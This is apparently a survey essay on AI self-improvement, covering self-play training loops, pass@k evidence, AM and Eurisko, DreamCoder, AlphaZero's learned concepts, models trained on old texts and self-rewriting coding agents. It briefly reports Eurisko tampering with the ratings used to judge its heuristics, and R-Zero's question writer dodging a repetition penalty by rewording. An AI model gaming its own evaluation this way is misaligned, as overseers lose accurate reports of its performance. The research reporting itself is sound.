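According to Chen and colleagues, Jie Huang and colleagues found that language models largely couldn't correct their own reasoning without external feedback, and that trying sometimes made their answers worse. Nearly every new system in the survey therefore checks its drafts against something other than the model's own assessment, such as the result of running code. One study of literary translation, with nine models and seven language pairs, found that revision mostly improved fluency, style and terminology,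 and was less reliable at fixing errors of meaning. Models are better at correcting their work without external feedback when a requirement is explicit and easy to check.

The 2024 result came from models that researchers had simply asked to reconsider. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models that check and revise their steps as they work, so the result is poor evidence that models can't learn to correct themselves. But that training usually relied on answers that something outside the model could check.

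### Exercises without human authors

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single language model both to invent programming exercises and to solve them. Each exercise consists of a program, an input and the resulting output, with one of the three hidden. For example, the program might double a number and add one, so that an input of 3 gives 7. The model may have to predict the 7, find an input that gives 7, or write the program from a short description and some pairs of inputs and outputs. Training works as follows:

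1. The model sees some of its earlier exercises and proposes a different one.
2. Python, an ordinary program for running code, runs the proposal twice. If it works and gives the same output both times, that output becomes the correct answer.
3. The model attempts the exercise several times, and Python checks the results.
4. The training program rewards correct solutions. It also rewards the proposal by 1 minus the share of attempts that succeeded, so an exercise that the model solves in two of eight attempts earns 0.75. An exercise that it always or never solves earns nothing.

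The researchers began with Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model with 7 billion weights that its developers had trained mainly on code. They gave it only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and the model could have started without it. Its average score on standard coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although every training exercise was about code.

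The best earlier model of this size scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 human-selected problems. But it started from the plain version of Qwen2.5-7B, and self-play reached only 46.8 from that version. The version that Qwen's developers trained to follow instructions scored 46.7. Self-play therefore replaced a good deal of human-written training material, but these figures don't show that it took the model much further than ordinary training would have.

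*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains two copies of a model without using a code interpreter. One copy, the Challenger, writes mathematics questions. The other, the Solver, answers each question several times, and its most common answer counts as correct. The Challenger gets the highest reward when about half the answers match the most common one, because such questions should be difficult but not impossible. The Solver then trains on moderately difficult questions and gets a reward whenever it gives the most common answer.

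Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion weights, gained 6.49 points on mathematics tests and 7.54 on general reasoning. Huang and colleagues reported that the larger Qwen3-8B-Base gained 3.81 points on general reasoning after three rounds.

Majority voting is useful when a model's mistakes are scattered and its correct answers agree. But if five of nine attempts give 12 and four give 15, the training rewards 12 even if the correct answer is 15, because the model's answers are checked only against each other.

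### What still comes from outside

The phrase "zero data" in both titles refers only to the exercises. Before this training, the base models had already learned from a vast amount of human writing. People also wrote the prompts, designed the rewards and chose the tests that showed whether the models had improved.

In Absolute Zero, the model gets an external signal from Python, which checks its output. But Python, like a proof checker, is a fixed program that a machine could contain from the start, so most of the improvement must have come from computation. This is good evidence against the claim that a system needs a steady supply of new facts to improve at all.

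Some models that train on their own output also take in outside information. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), a model writes its own questions and learns to answer them with a search tool, so new facts can enter its training in every round.

### Whether training adds new abilities

To separate new abilities from greater reliability, researchers use a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. To estimate it for one problem, they collect *n* attempts, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate

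pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. If 2 attempts out of 10 are correct, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large *k*. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. Its pass@1 is 10%, but its pass@50, the share of problems it is expected to solve at least once in 50 attempts, is over 99%. If training then gives it a 90% chance on eight of the problems and no chance on the other two, its pass@1 rises to 72% but its pass@50 falls to 80%.

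*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in many models. The study covers reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the same general kind of training that Absolute Zero uses, except that people wrote the problems. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on 821 competition problems that it had not trained on.

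| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition at least once in 1,024 attempts. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven. In a sample of about 50 coding problems, another trained model solved only one that its starting model had not.

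Lucky guesses explain little of this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

One proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning can reward only what a model produces. If the base model never tries a way of reasoning, training can't strengthen it. This resembles Fodor's argument that a learner can't gain a new hypothesis by testing the ones it already has. By contrast, when a small model learned to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, its scores rose however many attempts (*k*) it was allowed, so it could acquire new patterns of reasoning from another model.

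Researchers at NVIDIA reached a different conclusion in 2025 with a method called Prolonged Reinforcement Learning, or ProRL. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that many more training steps could expand the range of problems a model can solve. After thousands of steps, though, the gains shrank and the model stagnated or began to get worse. NVIDIA's next method, BroRL, uses more attempts per problem during training. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, increasing the attempts from 8 to 32 raised pass@k slightly, but the base model still did better at large *k*. Yue and colleagues left open whether more extensive training could surpass the base model, so both sets of results may be right.

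*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can take a model beyond what its base model can do, if it trains on a suitable sequence of tasks. The sequence could matter for the same reason that the learner with only NAND had to start from the parity of two bits. A model that fails every attempt at a hard problem gets no reward to learn from, but it may sometimes succeed after it has mastered easier problems.

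The best recent evidence for the other side comes from self-play. Wang and colleagues ran a self-play loop for 15 rounds and tested the model at several points on the same 500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each.

| Round | pass@1 | pass@8 | Distinct correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.58% | 73.8% | 2.704 |
| 4 | 42.99% | 75.4% | 2.643 |
| 8 | 38.28% | 68.6% | 2.087 |
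| 15 | 28.93% | 55.6% | 1.412 |

Both pass rates rose slightly up to round 4. After that, the model became less reliable and found fewer ways to solve each problem, so it was losing abilities as well as failing to gain new ones.

Current training methods probably do much more to make existing abilities reliable than to add new ones, at least in runs of a few hundred training steps. But greater reliability can make new tasks possible in practice. Suppose a task needs ten steps in a row, and the base model gets each step right one time in ten. It would complete the task about once in ten billion attempts, so nobody would have seen it succeed, even though it could already do every step. If training raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it completes the task about 35% of the time. Qualitative superintelligence concerns what minds can do in practice, so a high pass@k for a base model on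 short problems is weak evidence that training can't produce it.

### Why R-Zero gets worse

In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for ten rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base. The average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 46.17 to 49.10 by round three, then fell to 34.60 by round ten.

One cause was invalid questions. Li and colleagues had a much stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, judge samples of the questions. In round one 76.5% were valid, but by round five only 39.5% were. The rest had missing conditions, contradictory assumptions or similar faults. R-Zero's filter made this worse, since only 27.64% of the questions that passed it in round five were valid. The filter keeps questions on which the Solver's answers partly disagree, and a question with no correct answer can easily cause such disagreement.

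To test whether invalid questions harm training, the researchers trained the same base model on two sets of 1,273 questions. The sets shared 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in the first set, and the second set contained versions of them that GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired. The model scored 46.54 after training on the first set and 49.91 after training on the second.

The questions also became repetitive. The five most common types made up 17% of a sample in round one and 69% by round five. R-Zero penalises questions with similar wording, but the Challenger could avoid the penalty by rewording the same problem.

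Li and colleagues' own method, R-Quest, first trains the Solver to recognise invalid questions, using labels from GPT-5.6-Sol. A frozen copy of the base model then compares each new question with eight others and rejects it if any of them is essentially the same problem. The table compares the two methods after ten rounds.

| Measure | R-Zero | R-Quest |
|---|---|---|
| Average mathematics score (46.17 at the start) | 34.60 | 51.92 |
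| Share of the Solver's majority answers that are correct, on valid questions | 2.06% | 54.69% |

By the end, R-Zero was rewarding its Solver almost entirely for wrong answers, even on questions that had a correct answer. The validity check mattered most, and without it R-Quest also collapsed in the later rounds. Without the repetition check, the score declined more gradually and stayed above the base model's. Stricter limits on repetition made the questions more varied but lowered scores, perhaps because they removed harder versions of familiar problems.

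R-Quest isn't a closed loop, because a stronger model labelled the examples for the first stage, and those examples made up a small part of the training in every later round. The first stage alone added only 0.9 points, however, so most of the gain came from self-play. The model also got better at recognising invalid questions, and a version with a fixed judge of validity did worse. Judgement and problem-solving improved together in this experiment, which should be hard to achieve if the circularity objection is right. But the repeated use of the stronger model's labels may have caused some of the improvement in judgement.

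R-Quest also kept its early gains but added little to them. Its best score in the first five rounds was 51.64, a gain of 5.47 points, and the next five rounds added only 0.28. If gains kept shrinking at that rate, the total would never exceed about 5.8 points. Two measurements are too few to establish a trend, but they look much more like the gains of a compiler that runs out of ways to speed itself up than like an intelligence explosion.

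### Measuring what is left to learn

Wang and colleagues compared six self-training loops, including Absolute Zero and R-Zero, over 15 rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base. All six improved, levelled off and then declined. Better checking of answers was apparently not enough to prevent this, since Absolute Zero checks its answers with Python and the loop in the 15-round table used known correct answers.

They suggest that a loop stalls when a new round contains nothing that the previous round didn't. To measure this, they train a small separate model on the questions and answers from one round, then record how badly it predicts the text of that round and of the next. The difference is the learnable information gain of round *t*:

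*Cₜ* = average prediction error on round *t* − average prediction error on round *t* − 1.

If the small model's error per token is 1.2 on the old round and 1.5 on the new one, the gain is 0.3. A gain close to zero means the new text is much like the old. Further training then mainly raises the probability of answers the model already gives most often. This fits the data processing inequality, but the measure is also meant to show when the model's useful information is running out.

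In all six loops, the gain fell below a tenth of its first value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping after two consecutive rounds below that threshold raised the average final accuracy from 39.01 to 46.32, within 0.83 points of the best result possible by choosing the stopping point in hindsight.

Wang and colleagues also built a loop that uses the measure both to favour unfamiliar examples and to decide when to stop. On seven mathematics tests, it raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 42.58 to 53.55, compared with 48.94 for R-Zero. More of its advantage came from stopping in time than from choosing better examples.

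After the loop stopped, questions from public collections added another 2.12 points. The researchers removed the human-written answers, so the model had to produce and check its own. The useful outside information was therefore which questions to work on, somewhat like the hint children get when adults teach them a list of number words.

This measure wrongly rewards unpredictability. If the model began to write gibberish, the small model would predict it badly and the gain would go up. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using epiplexity, a measure from Finzi and colleagues that counts only structure a limited observer can learn. Random text therefore has low epiplexity.

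Liu and colleagues applied this to the three kinds of exercise from Absolute Zero. Exercises that require writing a program contained much more learnable structure than the other two kinds, and stronger models wrote exercises with more of it. The amount of structure found increased with the Solver's size up to a point and then fell, which the researchers attribute to memorising. Over repeated rounds of self-play, the amount of structure fluctuated sharply instead of rising.

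Liu and colleagues conclude that a loop can keep improving only if it produces more learnable information in each round. They propose that the abilities to set and judge exercises should keep pace with the ability to solve them, that the model should get more weights or more time to think as it improves, and that it should look for outside information. These proposals are sensible, and R-Quest offers some support for the first. But in their experiments, Liu and colleagues only diagnose existing loops and don't test one with all three features.

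### Small models and much stronger ones

None of these self-play experiments used a model with more than 14 billion weights, and the longest round-by-round comparisons covered 15 rounds. The researchers fixed each loop's design in advance. The model could change its weights, but it couldn't do what Li and colleagues did when they noticed that its questions were getting worse and rewrote the filter. A system that could do AI research might make such repairs itself.

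Stronger models may also avoid some of these failures. GPT-5.6-Sol could already recognise most invalid questions, which is why the researchers could use it as a judge. In Absolute Zero, coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, while Llama3.1-8B, from a different family, gained only 3.2. Three models from one family are too few to establish that gains keep growing with size. Liu and colleagues also warn that models sometimes score well after reinforcement learning by relying on memorised text, which makes results from a single family harder to interpret. A stronger model may also write questions whose faults are harder to detect.

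Absolute Zero shows that a system can improve by practising on exercises it wrote itself, and even a small model is enough to establish this. The failed experiments are weaker evidence about stronger systems, but they reveal faults that a stronger system would have to avoid, such as rewarding agreement instead of correctness and practising the same few problems.

Such a system would also need to know when it had stopped improving. In these experiments, people found the peak with tests that had known answers. Wang and colleagues' warning signal uses only the text the loop produces, but they still needed those tests to check whether it worked.

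## Experiments in which programs form new concepts

Test scores alone can't show whether a model has gained a new concept. This is easier to tell with some programs, because researchers know which concepts the program started with and can examine what it added. It also matters how the program found its additions and who decided they were worth keeping.

### How AM reached the prime numbers

Before he built Eurisko, Douglas Lenat wrote AM, the Automated Mathematician, for his 1976 doctoral thesis. It started with about 115 concepts from elementary set theory, such as sets, lists, union and equality, and had no concept of number. It also had about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for creating concepts, finding examples of them and rating how interesting they were. The heuristics also ranked a list of possible tasks, and AM always worked on the most promising one.

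AM stored the definition of each concept as a short program in the language Lisp. Its route to the primes ran roughly as follows:

1. AM tried out equality on pairs of lists and found that it rarely held. A heuristic recommended making such a concept less demanding.
2. In Lisp, two lists are equal if their first items are equal and the rest of each list is equal too. AM deleted the condition on the first items. The new test ignored what the items were, so it held whenever two lists had the same length.
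3. AM chose one standard list of each length, made of identical items. These lists served as whole numbers.
4. Operations on lists then gave arithmetic. For example, joining two lists adds their lengths.
5. A heuristic suggested running interesting operations backwards. Multiplication run backwards gives the divisors of a number.
6. Another heuristic suggested looking at extreme cases, so AM collected the numbers with very few divisors. The numbers with exactly two are the primes.

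AM later conjectured that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, but it could not prove anything.

Lenat wrote the heuristics that determined which concepts AM pursued. He also watched the program run and named concepts he recognised. The computer scientists Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued in 1984 that his published account didn't match the program closely, which makes it hard to tell how much AM did without help.

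### Why AM and Eurisko ran out of steam

AM produced fewer and fewer interesting concepts as it moved away from sets. Its heuristics suited set theory, and it couldn't write new ones for number theory. Its successor Eurisko, which Lenat developed until about 1984, treated heuristics as concepts too. For example, Eurisko could use one heuristic to detect that another was rarely useful and generate a narrower version.

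Eurisko designed fleets that won the American championship of a war game in 1981 and 1982. Lenat ran the program overnight and removed bad ideas in the morning, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit. In one run, a heuristic reached the highest rating only by adding its own name to the list of creators of other heuristics' discoveries. Eurisko could tamper with the ratings it used to evaluate its heuristics, and Lenat had to notice the problem.

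In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown attributed both programs' success and failure to how they represented concepts and heuristics. Lisp grew out of a mathematical theory of functions, and AM's definitions were only a few lines long, so a small random edit often produced another meaningful mathematical concept. For example, deleting one condition from the definition of list equality gave equality of length. The heuristics were much longer, and small edits to them usually produced nonsense. Lenat got Eurisko to work with a new format that divided each heuristic into many small parts, so that changing one part tended to produce something sensible.

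The new format mattered because trial and error rarely finds an improvement that requires several edits at once.

Hall thought AM and Eurisko had come closer than other early programs to the kind of learning researchers wanted. But he thought their search became unmanageable as the things they built grew more complex, and he saw the same limit in genetic programming, which breeds programs by mutation and selection. He pointed out that evolution faces this problem too and should have stalled at single-celled life. Since it didn't, he inferred that some technique keeps the search manageable as organisms become more complex, and he thought programmers could probably adapt it. One candidate for this technique is reusing parts that already work.

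### DreamCoder and the naming of useful fragments

DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues presented in 2021, is built around this kind of reuse. The researchers give it a small programming language and a set of problems, each consisting of example inputs and outputs. It then repeats three phases:

1. It searches for programs that solve the problems.
2. It looks for fragments that its solutions have in common, and adds the most useful ones to its language as named building blocks.
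3. It trains a neural network to guess which building blocks a problem needs. The network practises on solved problems and on random programs that DreamCoder makes from its current language.

In the second phase, a fragment is useful if naming it reduces the combined length of the language and the solutions. Suppose a fragment of 8 symbols occurs in five solutions, taking up 40 symbols. Defining it once and using a one-symbol name five times takes about 13, so the name saves about 27. DreamCoder can also find patterns shared by expressions that look different at first. For example, 5 + 5 and 8 + 8 both add a number to itself.

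In one experiment, DreamCoder started with basic operations on lists and numbers. It defined a function that finds the largest number in a list, and used it to build one that finds the *n*th largest. Within about ten minutes, it found a short program that uses this second function to sort a list by finding the number at each rank in turn. The researchers estimated that a blind search for the same program using only the original operations would have taken more than 10⁷⁰ years.

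The researchers also tested DreamCoder on problems it hadn't practised. Before learning, it solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing problems from a programming competition, with a limit of ten minutes each. After learning on 128 other problems, it solved 79.6%. The new building blocks and the trained network both contributed to this gain. In most of the areas that the researchers tested, a version without the naming phase solved fewer problems.

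DreamCoder used a measure of length to select which fragments to name, without human direction. The result still depended on which problems people had chosen. If none of the problems had involved sorting or ranking, the measure would not have favored naming a function that finds the *n*th largest number.

### What AlphaZero learned from the rules

AM and DreamCoder wrote down their new concepts as code. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games, and AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by the same method, stored theirs in the weights of a neural network. For any position, the network gives a probability for each move and a forecast of who will win. Google DeepMind trained it as follows:

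1. The program plays against itself. Before each move, it searches ahead, using the network to decide which continuations to examine.
2. When the game ends, the rules determine the result.
3. The training program adjusts the weights so that the network's move probabilities come closer to the search's preferences and its forecast comes closer to the result.

For each position, the training program reduces the quantity

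(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*),

where *z* is the result, *v* is the forecast, π(*a*) is the search's preference for move *a* and *p*(*a*) is the network's probability for it. (The full formula also penalises large weights.) Looking ahead usually gives better moves than the network's immediate guess, so the program can use its own search as a slightly stronger teacher. This is a good counterexample to the idea that a system can't learn from its own judgement, though the rules still decide each game.

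AlphaGo Zero found many of the standard corner sequences that human players use, and later dropped some of them in favour of variations that people hadn't played. It was slow to learn ladders, long zigzag chases that beginners learn early. Nobody had given it any of these concepts in advance, and it developed the familiar ones in a different order from human players.

A network can play well without having concepts in any interesting sense, so this success doesn't by itself show what AlphaZero represents. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that they could use activity inside AlphaZero's network to estimate many quantities that human players care about, such as king safety. The estimates were much worse early in training, so the network had acquired this information by playing. The study left open whether it had also acquired concepts that people lacked.

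### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In a study published in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to find such concepts in AlphaZero. When AlphaZero's network processes a position, each layer produces a long list of numbers, *z*. The researchers treated a concept as a list of coefficients, *v*. Multiplying each number in *z* by its coefficient and adding the products gives *v*·*z*, which measures how strongly the concept is present.

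To find candidates, they collected positions in which AlphaZero and a slightly weaker earlier version chose different moves. For each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred, *z*⁺, with worse ones that its search had considered, *z*⁻. They then looked for the *v* with the smallest total coefficients that satisfied

*v*·*z*⁺ > *v*·*z*⁻.

A vector of this kind picks out something that AlphaZero's preferred plans have and the rejected plans lack.

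The researchers tested novelty by running the network on positions from AlphaZero's own games and on positions from games between strong human players. For each set, they calculated the *k* main directions in which the network's activity varied. They then tried to reconstruct *v* from each set of directions:

novelty = error using the human directions − error using AlphaZero's directions.

For example, if the errors are 0.4 and 0.1, the novelty is 0.3. A candidate passed only if its novelty was positive for every *k* the researchers tried.

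Each candidate concept also had to be teachable. The researchers trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, then checked whether it chose AlphaZero's moves more often in new positions. They compared the results with those from training on unrelated positions, and most candidates failed the test.

Four of the world's top grandmasters then tried to learn the concepts that remained. They first attempted puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's recommended lines for those puzzles, with no explanation in words, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. Three grandmasters had 12 puzzles in each test and the fourth had 16.

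| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 42 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 25 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 17 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 |

All four grandmasters improved, but the fourth's gain was a single puzzle. The experiment had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style, or to puzzles whose solution is a quiet move instead of an obvious attack.

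The novelty test is also indirect, since it shows only that activity from human games is worse at reconstructing a concept than activity from AlphaZero's games. Strong players might have known the idea but rarely had a chance to use it, or the concept might be an unusual mixture of familiar ones. The grandmasters' low scores before training suggest that they didn't readily apply these ideas, which is better evidence of novelty than the reconstruction test alone.

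The study is good evidence that a machine can form useful concepts that experts had at least overlooked. But it is weak evidence about concepts that humans can't grasp in practice, because the researchers kept only concepts that an earlier network could learn from examples. They would have discarded any concept too difficult to teach this way before the grandmasters saw it.

### Models that have read only old texts

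In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training a language model only on knowledge from before 1911 and testing whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The newspaper report *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) describes an early attempt at such a test. The independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900, then gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it usually failed, and often just imitated the language of old physics texts.

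Hla also gave the model the thought experiment of a person in an accelerating lift, which led Einstein towards general relativity. Success with this prompt would have been hard to interpret, because choosing the right thought experiment was a large part of the discovery.

The other difficulty is that later text can leak into the training data. The model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* states that the standard base model "includes some post-1900 data" and describes a version that Hla built from a stricter base. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trace two leaks in their model, TypewriterLM, to library records, which may date a journal by the year it began. Later volumes of journals founded before 1913 therefore passed their filter, and the model learned about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964.

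Luo and colleagues asked several models about historical events and counted the answers that showed real knowledge, even if the model got the year wrong. They also tested the base models on easy multiple-choice questions from school science, most with four options.

| Model | Intended end of training text | Events known, before that date | Events known, after that date | School science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
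| GPT-1900 (Hla) | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% | 43.3% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% | 55.8% |

The leakage looks small, but a weak model may be unable to recall an event that its training text describes. Even a small leak could spoil a test of discovery. TypewriterLM's training text has 54 billion tokens. If one token in 10,000 came from after 1913, that would be 5.4 million tokens, or about 50 books, and a single popular account of relativity among them would be enough to spoil the test.

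Researchers often check a model's training cutoff by measuring whether later events surprise the model more. *Lüshi-1840 (2026)*, which describes a model of classical Chinese, shows that this check isn't sufficient. Surprise at events after 1840 also rose in models whose training text didn't stop in 1840, including one trained on a collection containing the test text.

Modern knowledge can also leak in after the main training. Hla's model learned to follow instructions by training on answers written by a modern language model. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, used a modern model to judge Talkie's answers and admit that this shaped its behaviour. Later information also got into their training text, so Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. They suggest testing whether such models could arrive at later inventions, such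 as the helicopter or Turing's 1936 account of computation, but report no such test.

In one reported experiment, Talkie could write some correct Python programs after seeing a few examples, although Python did not exist in 1930. Each correct program was either one line long or a small change to an example. In the best case, Talkie was given a function that shifts each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and it wrote the inverse function by changing a plus to a minus. It could use the idea of an inverse in an unfamiliar notation, but that is much less than inventing a theory of computation.

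These failures are weak evidence about what stronger systems could do. Hla's base model scored 23.9% on a harder set of school science questions, about what guessing would give. Old-fashioned language explains part of the weakness, since Luo and colleagues found that its score on a test of everyday reasoning rose from 32.3% to 36.0% when the questions were rewritten in an older style. Still, a person who couldn't answer school science questions wouldn't discover relativity either. The systems that proved major theorems in 2026 might do much better, but they have already read about relativity, so a correct answer wouldn't show that they could have discovered it.

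Disguising a discovery is one way to test a model that has already read about it. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient (2026)*, a modern model with 20 billion weights had to decide which of two theories reinterpreted the existing evidence. It was right 87% of the time with the usual names and 48% of the time when the researchers replaced them, while guessing would give 50%. It still recognised relativity every time from a characteristic formula. Accuracy also fell, from 83% to 25%, on two cases the researchers had made up, so recall may not explain the whole difference. The model may rely on meaningful names even when it has no history to remember.

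*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps? (2026)* proposes another approach, in which an AI system has to discover the hidden laws of an artificial world. This avoids the problem of leaked history if the laws are new. In a similar experiment that 张 describes, the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model data from many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system instead of finding one law for all of them.

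In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that such failures should be expected. He accepts that a language model could derive the consequences of Einstein's assumptions, but thinks it lacks a way to invent them, especially when there are too few observations to suggest them. He proposes fixing this with a model that can simulate the physical world and turn what it finds into formal premises. The historical case supports his point that more data alone wouldn't have produced general relativity. It doesn't show that a language model can't invent such assumptions, because a system could propose many unlikely premises and test what follows from each. Mathematicians had also developed the geometry of curved spaces before 1911, so the model in Hassabis's test could read about the mathematics it needed, but it would still have to connect that mathematics to gravity.

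### What people chose in advance

The languages of AM and DreamCoder could already express any computation, so neither program could gain expressive power. Their results concern concepts that a system can express but hasn't found. DreamCoder is a strong answer to the missing-concepts objection when the objection is about such concepts, because naming new concepts let the program find a solution it would otherwise never have found.

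AlphaZero is a counterexample to a different part of the objection, because nobody, including the program, had to describe its chess concepts before training produced them. A defender of Fodor would point out that its architecture allowed for those concepts from the start, but an untrained network has no practical grasp of king safety.

By choosing AM's starting language, people probably supplied a good deal of its success, if Lenat and Brown are right about Lisp. But when Ellis and colleagues gave DreamCoder only a basic set of operations from the Lisp of 1959, it still solved 20 simple programming problems and rediscovered two general patterns for processing lists that programmers use today. This took about a year of processor time, spread over several days on many processors. At least for small problems, the search could still succeed from a poor starting language, though it needed a lot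 of computation.

The choice of goal is harder to replace. A chess concept is worth keeping if it helps to win, and the rules determine who has won. DreamCoder worked on problems with known answers. A system that redesigns its thinking to do science could judge its concepts by whether they improve its predictions, but a promising concept may not do so until someone has developed it for years. When Copernicus put the sun at the centre, his astronomical tables were not clearly more accurate than the old ones.

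None of these programs detected that its own language or method was limiting it. Lenat saw that AM needed a way to produce new heuristics, and later that Eurisko's heuristics needed smaller parts. Both times, he redesigned the program himself.

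## Experiments in which AI systems rewrite their own code

Since 2025, researchers have built agents that study records of their own failures and rewrite their own code, doing some of the work that Lenat had to do for AM and Eurisko. These experiments are the closest tests so far of literal self-redesign, although in most of them the language model inside the agent never changes.

### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

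Schmidhuber's Gödel machine changes itself only after proving that the change is useful. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and some Python code that gives the model two tools. One tool runs commands, and the other views or replaces whole files. The system then repeats this cycle:

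1. It chooses an ancestor from an archive of earlier versions. Versions with high scores and few descendants are more likely to be chosen, but every version has some chance.
2. The chosen agent studies logs of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new version.
4. The new version attempts ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising versions attempt a further 140.
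5. The archive keeps every new version that runs and can edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The researchers ran 80 cycles over about two weeks. The agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The language model's weights stayed fixed, so the system changed only its scaffold. In the SWE-bench run, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet both wrote the changes and attempted the tasks. One change let the agent view selected lines of a file and replace a short piece of text instead of the whole file. Another made it attempt a task several times and ask a model to pick the best result. The system found out which techniques helped, but programmers already knew the techniques themselves, so the experiment provides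 little evidence about the missing-concepts objection.

The archive turned out to be important. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from cycles 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, and a system that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded them.

### How much of the gain was recursive

The researchers also ran weaker versions of the system. The Polyglot scores in this table come from a sample of 50 tasks, on which the original agent scored 14%.

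| System | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample | New versions that could edit code (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| The original agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Always builds on the best version | 39.7% | 30.0% | Not reported |
| No archive, always builds on the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |

The second row is the most direct test of recursion. That system did not use improved agents to write later changes, yet its SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. A little over a third of the full system's gain therefore seems to have come from using improved agents to make further improvements. Progress also slowed early in the system that didn't do this.

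This is better evidence for recursive self-improvement than self-compiling compilers provide, but it isn't very strong. The ten-point difference on Polyglot amounts to five tasks. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, so its result was fairly stable, but the researchers report no repeat runs for the weaker versions.

Some of the improvements also worked with other models. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 59.5% in the improved SWE-bench agent, compared with 19.0% in the original agent. But the agent from the Polyglot run, which had used OpenAI's o3-mini for the test tasks, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Polyglot score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. The changes made in that run may have corrected weaknesses of o3-mini that Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't share.

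### Changing the method of improvement

People wrote the rules by which the Darwin Gödel Machine chose ancestors and maintained its archive, and the agent couldn't edit them. The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses a different rule, because an agent's own score turned out to be a poor guide to how good its descendants would be. It pools the results of an agent and all its descendants:

value of an agent = tasks they solved ÷ tasks they attempted.

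Suppose agent A solves 6 of 10 tasks and its two descendants solve 2 and 1. Agent B solves only 4, but its descendants solve 6 and 8. A and its descendants have solved 9 of 30 tasks, while B and its descendants have solved 18, so the system is more likely to build on B. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the designers proved that a system with access to each agent's true long-run value could, under certain assumptions, simulate a Gödel machine. A real system can only estimate this value from the descendants it has tested.

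*Hyperagents* (2026) goes further by combining the part that performs tasks and the part that writes modifications in one program, and letting the agent edit all of it. The agent can therefore change how it produces later changes. Eurisko could do something similar with its rules of thumb, but a language model contains far more knowledge of programming than Eurisko did.

An earlier system, Gödel Agent, replaced its method for playing the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* reports that the agent switched from using a language model to running a search algorithm, and then solved every puzzle. The algorithm was standard, but the agent chose it without being told to.

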